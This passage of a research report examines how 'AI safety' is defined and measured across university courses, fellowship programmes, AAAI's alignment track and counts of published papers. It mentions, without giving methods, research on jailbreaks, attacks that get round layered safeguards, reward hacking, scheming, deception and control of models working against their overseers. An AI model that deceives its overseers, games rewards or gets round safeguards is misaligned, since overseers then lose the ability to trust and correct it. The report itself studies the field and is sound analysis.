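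BlueDot's course now starts with material much more closely related to today's products. Students spend an hour and forty minutes on evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous and whether it will. They then choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and study how that company tests for safety. In a later unit, they assume that training has failed and plan how to limit the harm.

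BlueDot Impact's technical course no longer has weeks on general intelligence, misaligned goals and routes to catastrophe. It has also dropped governance and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* still had a full unit on each of those two subjects, so BlueDot made these cuts after 2023. It moved much of the material elsewhere, and now teaches strategy, governance and biosecurity as separate courses. It strongly recommends taking the strategy course before the technical one. A student who takes only the technical course may learn many safety techniques without hearing the full argument that once motivated them. MIT's reading group still covers timelines and misaligned goals in much the old order.

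Harvard's course covers more kinds of harm than either of the others. The topics it adds include attacks on models, emotional reliance on chatbots, economic disruption, warfare and mass surveillance, which is the closest topic to privacy on the schedule. Existential risk takes up 2 of its 13 weeks, compared with 3 of 7 in Ngo's course, but this comparison is between two institutions and doesn't show a decline at either. Harvard does not appear to have reduced its coverage of the subject since. The first six lectures of its fall 2026 edition included cyber capabilities, recursive self-improvement and reward hacking, and one of the guests was Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts rapid AI progress (Barak, 2026).

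The material added to these courses covers companies' current concerns, especially testing, jailbreaks and users' wellbeing, more than fairness or privacy. The courses offer little evidence that fairness or privacy research has displaced existential risk in teaching.

### What becomes of participants

MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", and that its fellows have produced more than 215 publications in four years. Such figures show that many participants enter the field, but not how many would have entered it anyway.

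*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit by an evaluation specialist, checked the published evidence from 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR and BlueDot Impact. None had published a comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact reported that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but did not define an impactful role, so readers cannot tell from the figure which definition of safety BlueDot was using.

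MATS, one of the more open programmes, published an alumni survey with a 46% response rate, in which 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the result look stronger than "probably" alone would. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, only 8% said that the programme had made their publication's quality "much higher". There is also some direct evidence that fellows were already heading into the field, since 24% of the winter 2023–24 scholars said they might otherwise have spent those months on independent alignment research without a mentor.

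The audit proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Suppose that a programme admits everyone who scores at least *c*, and let *Y* be 1 for an applicant who works full-time on AI safety eighteen months later and 0 for one who does not. The programme's effect on people near the threshold is then approximately

E[*Y* | score just above *c*] − E[*Y* | score just below *c*].

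If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second were working in the field, the effect would be 15 percentage points. A programme that reported only the 60% would make its effect look four times as large. Each cohort is small, so the audit recommended pooling results from several programmes.

This would be harder at MATS than the audit suggests, because mentors choose the final fellows from their own ranked lists. The summer 2026 program had a clearer cut-off one stage earlier, where about 600 applicants advanced on a composite score. Comparing applicants on either side of that cut-off would measure the effect of reaching the last round, and most of those who reached that round did not get a place.

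Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the programme mainly aimed to speed talented people into safety careers, not to recruit only those who would never have got there. That is a reasonable goal, but MATS could also test whether it meets that goal by measuring how much sooner fellows found safety work than a comparison group did.

Finding work may be the harder part. The audit cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026 alone. In October, BlueDot Impact (2026) quoted its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, as saying that two to three thousand people were working full-time "on trying to make AI go well". If both figures are roughly right, there are nearly as many fellows in a single year as people in the whole workforce they hope to join. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations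 lacked senior researchers to supervise newcomers, and that AI automation was raising the standard for human applicants. Many fellows will therefore have to look outside the specialist organizations, and whether their later work still counts as AI safety will depend on whose definition is used.

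## What have conferences accepted under the heading of safety?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest general AI conferences each year. Since 2023 the conference has had a special track for safety research, with its own chairs and call for papers. AAAI has renamed the track twice, from "Safe and Robust AI" to "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" and then to "AI Alignment". The organizers started from the engineers' meaning of safety and have moved a long way towards the narrow definition. The papers they accepted are more varied than the calls suggest.

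### Three names in five editions

Organizers advertised the first AAAI special track on safe and robust AI in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT (agents mailing list, *AAAI-23 Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*, 2022). AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* warned of shortcomings that "can result in catastrophic failures". The organizers meant algorithms that can't guarantee safety or cope with uncertainty in fields such as robotics and medicine, rather than machines that escape human control. Their topics included formal verification, safe control and measuring risk.

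For 2024, the organizers of AAAI's special track added "Responsible" to its name. The *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* also added three topics: explainability, fairness, and problems specific to generative AI, such as made-up answers and leaked information. Authors choose keywords from a fixed list to help the conference match papers with reviewers. The organizers added keywords for explainability and generative AI but not for fairness, so researchers could submit papers on fairness but had no keyword for the topic.

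| Edition | Name of the track | Topics | Keywords | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Safe and Robust AI | 9 | 14 | 3, from MIT, Carnegie Mellon and a NASA laboratory |
| 2024 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | 12 | 18 | 5, including the original 3 |
| 2025 | AI Alignment | 8 | 12 | 5, all new, 2 of them from Anthropic |
| 2026 | AI Alignment | 8 | 12 | 3, all from universities |
| 2027 | AI Alignment | 10 | 22 | 2, both from MIT |

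The track changed most in 2025, when AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* replaced the old topics with eight others, including value alignment, scalable oversight, governance and superintelligence. Verification, uncertainty and fairness were no longer topics of their own. Robustness remained, but now included deliberate attempts to misuse a system. The call's rule on how many papers an author could submit still used the old track's initials, which suggests that AAAI had renamed the track rather than added one. All five chairs were new, and one of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT researcher who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, has chaired the track ever since.

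The new organizers also published review criteria, which the 2023 and 2024 calls had not set out separately. Reviewers were to judge whether a paper addressed a problem central to building safe and secure systems "aligned with human values", and whether it engaged with earlier work on alignment. The other two criteria were novelty and the quality of the evaluation. Authors could not move a paper between this track and the main conference, so they had to choose between the two groups of reviewers before submitting.

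These criteria give authors a reason to relabel their work. Someone with a new method for verifying neural networks would benefit from citing alignment papers, even if the proofs didn't change. Finding out how many authors did this would require earlier drafts of their papers.

AAAI (2025) kept the same topics and criteria for the 2026 edition. For 2027, AAAI (2026) replaced "Superintelligence" with "Recursive self-improvement and automated AI research" and added two topics, on how people interact with AI and on its effects across society. The new keywords include prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) and "Manipulation and Sycophancy" (sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear). The organizers also combined participation (involving the people affected in choosing a system's values), a topic since 2025, with pluralistic alignment. They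 added a fifth review criterion, which rewards measurements, datasets and tools that other researchers can use.

The 2027 call is broader than the two before it, but it does not return to the 2023 topics. The organizers wrote that alignment questions arise both at the frontier and in systems "already widely deployed". The additions come mostly from problems with chatbots and AI agents, much like the material that BlueDot Impact and Harvard have added to their courses. The conference takes place in February 2027, so for now the call shows only what the organizers wanted.

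### From verification to language models

AAAI (2024) lists 109 papers under "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI". The first "AI Alignment" track had 66 papers (AAAI, 2025), and the 2026 track had 106. Reviewers had about 23,000 main-track papers to consider for the 2026 conference, nearly twice as many as the year before (AAAI, 2026), so the alignment track may well have grown more slowly than the conference as a whole.

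The track's subject matter shifted towards language models, which appear in nine of the 109 titles from 2024 and 52 of the 106 from 2026. The word "verification" appears in three titles in 2024, three in 2025 and none in 2026, although a few of the 2026 papers still offer provable guarantees, described in other terms. Judging by titles, papers on fairness or social bias went from nine in 2024 to two in 2025 and four in 2026, so they made up less of the track after it became "AI Alignment".

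The new name explains at most part of these changes, because language models spread throughout AI research in those years. A track still called "Safe and Robust AI" would also have received many papers about them.

Some researchers kept working on much the same problem while their papers appeared under different safety labels, so sorting papers by track can make them seem to have changed fields. Matthias König and Holger Hoos study how to check that neural networks withstand small changes to their inputs. In 2023 they presented an assessment of verification methods at SafeAI, a workshop held alongside the AAAI conference. In 2024 they had a paper on selecting robust networks more quickly in the "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" track. In 2025 they and a different co-author published a paper on when to stop a verification algorithm under "AI Alignment".

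Others did change direction. Akifumi Wachi published on safe reinforcement learning in the 2024 track, and in 2026 co-wrote a paper on corrupting the preference data used to align language models. The track also published work that fit its new name from the start. For example, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), co-written by Stuart Russell, extends the original off-switch model.

### The 2026 papers, title by title

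dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), part of a computer science bibliography, lists all 106 papers in the 2026 alignment track. The table sorts them by title alone. Each paper counts once, in the first row whose description its title fits.

| Subject | What the title mentions | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight, misaligned goals and governance | Oversight of AI, misalignment, deception, manipulation or governance | 11 | *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* |
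| Attacks and defences | An attack, a way round a safeguard, or a defence | 16 | *STACK* |
| Social bias | Bias or ethical concerns about groups of people | 4 | *Silenced Biases* |
| Safe behaviour | Safety, risk, refusals or toxic output | 14 | *MobileSafetyBench* |
| Explanation | Interpretability, explanation, transparency or probing of a model | 8 | *Beyond Transcription* |
| Human values and preferences | Morals, culture, opinions, users' preferences, or alignment as a general problem | 19 | *MoralReason* |
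| Reliability and privacy | Robustness, guarantees, calibration, false output, privacy or deliberate forgetting | 15 | *TWINFUZZ* |
| Something else | None of the above | 19 | *MegaCoin* |
| **Total** | | **106** | |

The share of papers that counts as safety depends on which rows are included. The first row is closest to the original concerns of the existential-safety community and has about 10% of the papers. Adding the rows for attacks and defences and for safe behaviour raises the share to 39%, which is probably too high for the narrow definition, since the attacks include one on a system that predicts stock prices. Under the broad definition, the share could reach 82% if every paper outside the last row aims to prevent or reduce harm. Some may not, because a researcher can make a model explainable simply to make it more useful.

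The first row includes two papers on scalable oversight by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues. One provides annotated examples of flawed reasoning, and the other examines confirmation bias as an obstacle to supervising AI. The row also has a paper on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Of its two governance papers, one is about detecting developers who split up their computing to avoid oversight, and the other is about systems for reporting harms from AI. *STACK*, in the second row, attacks the layered safeguards that developers put around language models. Someone who wants to stop misuse would recognize all of this as safety research.

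The most surprising papers are in the last row. *MegaCoin* is about how well vision-language models perceive colour, *EssayBench* tests how well language models write essays in Chinese, and *MedAtlas* tests medical reasoning. Another paper, on diagnosing melanoma, is in the explanation row only because its title begins with "Explainable".

However, a title is poor evidence that a paper doesn't belong under safety. *Democratizing Diplomacy* is in the last row because its title mentions only a way of testing language models on a board game. Diplomacy is a game of negotiation and betrayal, so the paper may well cover deception. Another paper in that row deals with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing, which matters if people rely on one model to grade another. Titles can also make a paper sound closer to safety than it is. One title is about how much language models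 "cheat" on evaluations, but the subtitle refers to overestimated test scores, which might have nothing to do with a model's intentions.

Several of these papers could have been sorted differently. A paper on the trade-offs of pluralistic values counts under safe behaviour because its title includes "safety". Without that word, it would have gone in the values row. Reading the abstracts would settle many such cases. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has a dataset of papers from the 2026 conference with their abstracts and tracks, which others can use to redo the sort.

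### When alignment means matching

Part of the variety may come from the word "alignment". Researchers in translation and computer vision used it to mean matching one thing to another, such as a word to its translation, long before it referred to aligning AI with human values. Some titles in the 2026 track appear to use it in the older sense. *SRAM* proposes a "Shape-Realism Alignment Metric" for judging 3D shapes. *Align to Structure* aligns language models with "structural information", which might help a model write better-organized text but has no obvious connection to human values.

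Other titles fall between the two meanings. *DETONATE* is about "text-to-image alignment", which usually means matching a picture to the words a user typed, but it also uses a method for training on people's preferences. A paper on anticipating accidents is also about matching, because it compares a model's visual attention with people's, but a car engineer would certainly call preventing accidents safety.

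The earlier names were less open to this confusion, since "safe" and "robust" don't have a second technical meaning that covers picture captions. By choosing a term closer to the narrow definition, the organizers may have attracted papers that have little to do with either definition. The review criteria should have filtered out some of them, but the number is unclear without the list of rejected papers.

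### How a menu changes the label

Most large conferences have no separate safety track. Authors choose a subject area from a list when they submit, and the organizers decide which subjects to group together on that list.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, put "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" on one line of its public topic lists for 2026 and 2027. The area that authors selected when submitting to the 2025 and 2026 conferences had a longer name that put "alignment" before fairness, safety and privacy. A study of biased lending and a study of deceptive models would therefore have had the same label.

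ACL's *Main Conference*, the call for the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 meeting, lists "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" and "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" as separate areas. But many computational linguistics conferences share a pool of reviewers run by ACL Rolling Review, whose late-2026 list of areas includes ethics but has no area named for safety or alignment. Authors must choose an area, and a researcher with a new jailbreak could reasonably pick ethics, language modelling or AI agents. A later reader couldn't tell from any of those areas that the paper was about safety.

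When a conference merges or renames its subject areas, the number of papers counted as safety research can change even if the research does not. Suppose a conference accepts 20 papers under "safety" and 30 under "fairness" every year, then merges the two areas into "safety and fairness". The number of papers in areas with "safety" in the name would rise from 20 to 50. If the organizers then renamed the merged area "societal considerations", the count would drop to zero.

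Similar work can also end up in different categories. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, one of three papers ICLR named outstanding in 2025, was submitted in the combined area. At AAAI's 2026 conference, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues examined a closely related weakness in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They found that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer and leaves later parts largely unchanged, which helps explain why attackers can get round it. Their paper isn't in the alignment track, even though it fits that track's topics better than many papers that are. The track is therefore both a mixed and an incomplete record of AAAI's safety research.

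Fairness papers are also spread across different parts of the conference. In 2026 dblp lists an outside evaluation of fairness in LinkedIn's talent search under AI for Social Impact, a different special track. AAAI also has a main-track section for the philosophy and ethics of AI. A fairness researcher could therefore submit a paper to at least three places, only one of which would have classed it as alignment research.

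### Meetings devoted to safety

Workshop organizers can define safety themselves rather than fit it to a conference's list of topics. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the fifth SafeAI workshop, which took place in the same month as AAAI's first "Safe and Robust AI" track. The workshop's organizers wanted to connect short-term and long-term concerns and to bring ethical and legal questions into engineering. They included John McDermid, a safety researcher at York, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which has long funded work on existential risk. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, Roman Yampolskiy, and people from Airbus, BMW and NASA.

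The workshop accepted 28 of 48 submissions, 17 as full papers and 11 as posters. Most were on familiar engineering subjects, such as safety cases for medical devices, detecting unusual inputs and resisting attacks. One, which Russell co-authored, was about learning a reward from several human teachers. Neither general intelligence nor existential risk appears in any of the 28 titles, but the organizers invited Russell and two others to discuss artificial general intelligence and alignment on a panel.

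A related workshop, AISafety, kept to much the same subjects. Its 2024 edition in Korea included one session on validation methods and another on adversarial learning, security and privacy (dblp, 2024). Robustness had been a large part of both workshops' programmes all along, so neither had to broaden its idea of safety to include it.

In December 2024, a workshop on socially responsible language models at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, aimed to start a dialogue between "the AI safety and FATE" communities (FATE stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics). This aim implies that the organizers still saw two communities, although ICLR's menu had one area for both. The people listed for the workshop include David Krueger, who has complained about the dilution of "AI safety".

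In 2026 ICLR hosted a workshop on fairness in alignment procedures and in AI agents. Its organizers argued that older fairness methods, developed mainly for systems that make predictions, were no longer enough for advanced AI. They kept "fairness" in the workshop's title but made alignment its subject, so fairness researchers could take up a new topic under their own field's name.

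## How much safety research is published, and how far does the count depend on the definition?

Estimates of the number of AI safety papers range from about 600 to about 56,000. Some of that gap comes from which journals and conferences researchers searched, but much of it comes from what they counted as safety. Under the narrow definition, the leading AI conferences have accepted a few thousand safety papers since 2020. Safety research also grew by far the fastest under this definition, from under 1% of accepted papers in 2020 to more than 6% in 2025.

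### From 608 papers to 56,000

The largest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that follows trends in research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the total at about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later put it at about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, still about 2%. The newest figures, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024. They don't include a total, but 11,829 articles had an American author, and these were 21% of all AI safety articles, which implies a total of roughly 56,000.

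Other researchers have counted papers at selected conferences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to sort papers into safety and ethics.

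Two counts use the narrow definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis with a searchable website, tracks ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), three leading machine-learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers the same three plus AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) simply searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for the words "AI safety" or "safe AI".

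| Count | Corpus and years | What counts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | Very broad, with robustness, explainability and bias | Classifier trained with keyword rules | Roughly 56,000 |
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences, 2019–2025 | Responsible AI, with safety as one of four parts | Keywords | 329 papers in 2019, 1,521 in 2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | AI conferences, including NeurIPS and FAccT | Broad safety, with robustness and explainability | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874 safety, 2,959 ethics, 609 mixed |
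| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Narrow | Language model | 2,328 (4.2%), rising from 0.3% to 8.3% |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Narrow | Language models in two stages | 2,182 (3.1%), rising from 0.5% to 6.4% |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus, 1995 to June 2025 | The words "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Phrase search | 608 |

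ETO's definition covers research on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real use, with few harmful side effects. It includes fairness research because ETO treats discrimination as a failure to work as intended. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* gives the example of credit-scoring software, whose makers presumably don't want it to discriminate illegally. The definition leaves out research agendas, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, and most privacy research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not count, because it mostly sets out problems for others to solve.

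To apply this definition to so many articles, Georgetown staff first labelled a sample by hand. ETO then wrote rules, based mostly on keywords, to predict whether an article was about safety, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out qualified. Finally, it trained a classifier on the labels these rules produced. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes picks out the wrong articles and that the definition is "broad by design". Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that the Georgetown researchers had chosen this definition over one limited to existential risk.

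ETO's three totals don't show how output grew, because the underlying data must have changed between editions. In the 2018–2023 edition, 30% of about 45,000 articles had American authors, or about 13,500. The newest edition, which covers 2019–2024, has only 11,829. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, since the same edition shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information about authors' affiliations, which may explain the difference.

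Azmi and colleagues found 445 publications from 2019 to 2024, and ETO's newest edition has more than a hundred times as many for the same years. The two databases differ, and Azmi and colleagues describe their 608 publications as the "most cited", so their search may have found others. Even so, most of the research that ETO calls AI safety evidently doesn't use the phrase in its title, abstract or keywords. The same seems true at the big conferences. Only 17 of the 608 came from NeurIPS, where the narrow counts suggest well over a hundred safety papers in 2024 alone.

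A phrase search is still useful for finding who uses the name. Roman Yampolskiy, whom the University of Louisville credits with coining the term, has the most publications in the collection, with 25. Use of the phrase grew from 38 publications in 2020 to 198 in 2024, while Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers rose from 34 to 580. Research on these topics has apparently grown faster than use of the name.

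### How language models sorted 69,290 papers

A keyword search can't distinguish between different senses of "alignment", or of "bias", which can be a statistical term. Silva and Oduro therefore used language models to read each paper's title and abstract.

In the first stage, a model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash put each paper into one of four classes:

- **AI safety** follows the narrow definition and includes research on interpreting highly capable systems.
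- **AI ethics** covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
- **Reliability and explainability** covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or already deployed models.
- **General machine learning** covers everything else.

Silva and Oduro told the model to label unclear cases as safety or ethics, because a later check could remove papers that didn't belong but could not recover any the model had dropped. This stage kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics.

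In the second stage, a newer version of the same model reread those papers, using a prompt of about 4,100 words with worked examples of difficult cases. The model scored how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro discarded the papers that scored 1, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Without this step, the safety total would have been nearly 50% larger.

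Silva and Oduro tested the method by giving samples of the papers to a model from a different family, Gemma 4. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage. On whether to confirm it in the second, they agreed 85% of the time. That sounds high, but most papers passed the second stage, so two models that usually answered yes would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called Cohen's *κ* corrects for this:

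*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A *κ* of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *κ* was 0.89 for the first stage and 0.46 for the second, where raters agreed 85% of the time but would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Another statistic, which is more reliable when one answer dominates, was 0.79 for the second stage.

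One of the two researchers then judged the cases on which the models gave different answers. This researcher sided with the original model in only 12 of 30 cases from the first stage, but in 29 of 34 from the second. In the other 18 first-stage cases, the researcher would have dropped a paper that the original model had kept. Silva and Oduro had chosen to risk this kind of mistake, which the second stage can correct.

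This check missed any mistake that both models made, because the reviewer looked only at disagreements. The second stage also couldn't move a paper from one class to another, so a safety paper wrongly classed as ethics stayed there. All these labels depend on what authors chose to put in their abstracts.

These weaknesses affect the estimate of the field's size more than the estimate of its growth. The number of papers that passed the first stage and the number that passed both stages rose in much the same way, so the measured growth doesn't depend on how strict the second stage was.

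### What happens when ethics counts as safety

In Silva and Oduro's figures for 2025, 1,282 of 20,160 accepted papers were about safety and 1,213 were about ethics. Counting both as safety would nearly double the safety count, to 2,495, and would also give a quite different growth rate.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | |
| Safety, narrow definition | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 13 times |
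| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 1.3 times |
| Safety and ethics together | 352 (5.1%) | 2,495 (12.4%) | 2.4 times |

Under the wider definition, safety research was already a sizeable field in 2020 and its share has more than doubled since, but under the narrow definition it barely existed in 2020. A claim that safety research has "exploded" may therefore be true under one definition and exaggerated under another, even though both are applied to the same papers.

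Even with ethics added, the count still falls short of the broad definition, which would also include research on robustness and explainability whenever its purpose is to prevent harm. Silva and Oduro's comparison with Roytburg and Miller, based on 4,317 papers that both teams had classified, gives some idea of how much this omission matters. In their first stage, Silva and Oduro classified as ethics 81% of the 2,091 papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but classified as safety only 27% of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller called safety. They put 31% of those 1,882 papers under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics.

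The two teams thus largely agreed about which papers were ethics but not about which were safety. The disagreement about safety was mostly deliberate. Roytburg and Miller followed an older research agenda that treated robustness and uncertainty as safety problems, whereas Silva and Oduro wanted the definition that AI companies use to decide which risks require action. Some of the disagreement seems to have come from vocabulary. Roytburg and Miller's safety papers included research on conservative reinforcement learning, which Silva and Oduro's model classified as general machine learning.

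### Could relabelling explain the growth?

The two narrow counts put fairness and general reliability in classes of their own, so a paper on correcting bias in lending software shouldn't count as safety research just because the researcher starts calling it "AI safety". Relabelling of this kind can't explain a 13-fold rise in safety's share unless the language models often failed to follow their classification instructions. If large numbers of fairness papers had changed class, one might also expect ethics research to have shrunk as safety grew, but it didn't.

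Researchers can still move into the safety category by changing what they study. Silva and Oduro class attacks on image classifiers as reliability, but attacks on large language models as safety. A research group that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would have moved from reliability to safety, perhaps with much the same questions and methods. Silva and Oduro also class methods for keeping training data private as ethics, but attacks that extract such data from a large language model as safety. Some of the growth in safety research therefore probably comes from people who followed the shift to language models.

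In a few cases, a paper's label depends more on its wording. Papers on social bias in language models count as ethics unless they treat bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, for example by testing safeguards. Rewriting a fairness paper's abstract in those terms might well change its label.

Stanford HAI counted keywords and found that responsible AI has stayed at about 8% of papers at the large general conferences since 2019. If this is right, the wider field has grown only as fast as the conferences, and safety in the narrow sense has taken up a larger share of it. That would be consistent with researchers having moved to safety from neighbouring topics.

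But 8% looks too low for 2025. Silva and Oduro found that safety made up 6.4% of papers at the machine-learning and language conferences and ethics another 4.2%, a total of 10.6% before adding the general explainability research that Stanford HAI also counts. The two groups of conferences aren't identical, but Stanford HAI's keyword search probably missed many papers. The flat line is therefore weak evidence that researchers simply switched topics. A better test would follow individual researchers from year to year, which none of these counts does.

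The agreement between the two narrow counts is weaker evidence than it seems. Their figures for safety's share differ by no more than half a percentage point in 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025. But both used DeepSeek models to read titles and abstracts, their classes have almost the same names, and they have three conferences in common. A mistake in the classification scheme would probably appear in both. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one team's handling of the data, but a count by people who had defined safety research independently would be a stronger check.

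### Interpretability, attacks and training

Most of the safety papers at these conferences are about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. These three subjects make up 72% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count and 60% of those in the tracker.

| Main subject | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Tracker, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
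| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Scheming and deception | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Control | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| Biological risk | 1 (under 0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Everything else | 209 (9.6%) | 166 (7.1%) |
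| **Total** | **2,182** | **2,328** |

Control, deception, biological risk and tests for dangerous capabilities together account for 28 papers (1.3%) in Silva and Oduro's count and 101 (4.3%) in the tracker. "Control" here means preventing harm from a model even if it is working against its overseers. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research.

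The numbers support only the narrower claim that few conference papers deal directly with those four subjects. Many people work on interpretability or scalable oversight because they hope to prevent catastrophe. A paper on how a small model does addition might come from a researcher looking for a way to detect deception, or equally from one who is simply curious. The counts don't separate these motives, because Silva and Oduro's rules class any interpretability research that gives general insight into how models work as safety, even when the model is a toy. Rejecting that rule and removing all interpretability papers would reduce the count of safety papers from 2,182 to 1,421.

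The mix of topics has also changed. In Silva and Oduro's data, research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking, testing and constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. This fits the changes in university courses and in AAAI's alignment track, which both added more material about chatbots.

Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of the 34 safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% of the 1,282 in 2025, which is a change from about six papers to about eight. The subject stayed roughly the same size while the rest of the field grew. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared", which is true only of its share.

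The two counts disagree about the early percentages, which depend on very few papers. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro found interpretability well ahead from the start. The tracker's criteria for safety research may have included more work on attacks against older systems. The tracker has only 26 safety papers for 2020, so a handful of borderline cases could have changed the order.

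### What conferences leave out

Much safety research never reaches a conference's main programme. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety and that new work often appears in preprints and blogs. They gathered most of their papers from the websites of research organizations and individuals. Their totals of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers don't show the relative size of the fields, because the ethics papers are everything from two conferences. Arb Research's yearly review of safety research covers blog posts as well as papers.

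Silva and Oduro also excluded workshops, journals and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Leaving out those tracks probably matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities, since a new test is often a benchmark. The 1.3% therefore probably understates the amount of research on those four subjects, though nobody has measured by how much.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a count that tries to include preprints. Its author started with about 350 known safety papers and found about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's model Claude then picked out the ones it could confidently classify as safety papers, and the resulting database has close to 4,000 papers. This method favours work connected to the original 350 and misses most blog posts, so it covers established literature better than work outside it. The author, a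 newcomer to the field, was disappointed by the result and suspected that most of the papers lacked substance and did more for academic careers than for preventing catastrophe.

### Who is behind the new papers?

The tracker's team also searched the full text of safety papers for links to known safety organizations, fellowship programmes and funders. Their list included AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For 2019, they found links in five of nine papers (56%). For 2026, they found links in 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve (16%).

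The fall from 56% is much less certain than it looks, because each paper in 2019 counted for 11 percentage points. The low share in 2026 is based on far more papers. The search covered only a chosen list of organizations, the first page of each paper and the beginning of its acknowledgments, and the team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. If it missed 10% of the linked papers in 2026, the true share would be only slightly different, at about 17%. Organizations missing from the list could change the share more. The 2026 figures also don't yet include NeurIPS.

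The number of papers linked to these organizations rose from 5 to 150, while the number with no detected link rose from 4 to 804. Open Philanthropy, the philanthropic funder that appears most often, is credited in 120 papers across all the years. Among organizations that hosted or led the research, the MATS fellowship appears most often, with 48 papers. Both are important within the safety community, but most of the conference papers that now meet even a narrow definition of safety seem to come from researchers outside it.

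## When is robustness research safety research?

Robustness research counts as safety research under the broad definition if its purpose is to prevent harm. Under the narrow definition, what could go wrong also matters. Work to stop users from persuading a chatbot to help with a weapon qualifies, but work to stop a phone app from mistaking a granola bar for a hot dog doesn't. Researchers have used similar methods on both kinds of problem, so a paper's methods alone don't show whether it is safety research.

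### From misread photographs to a safety agenda

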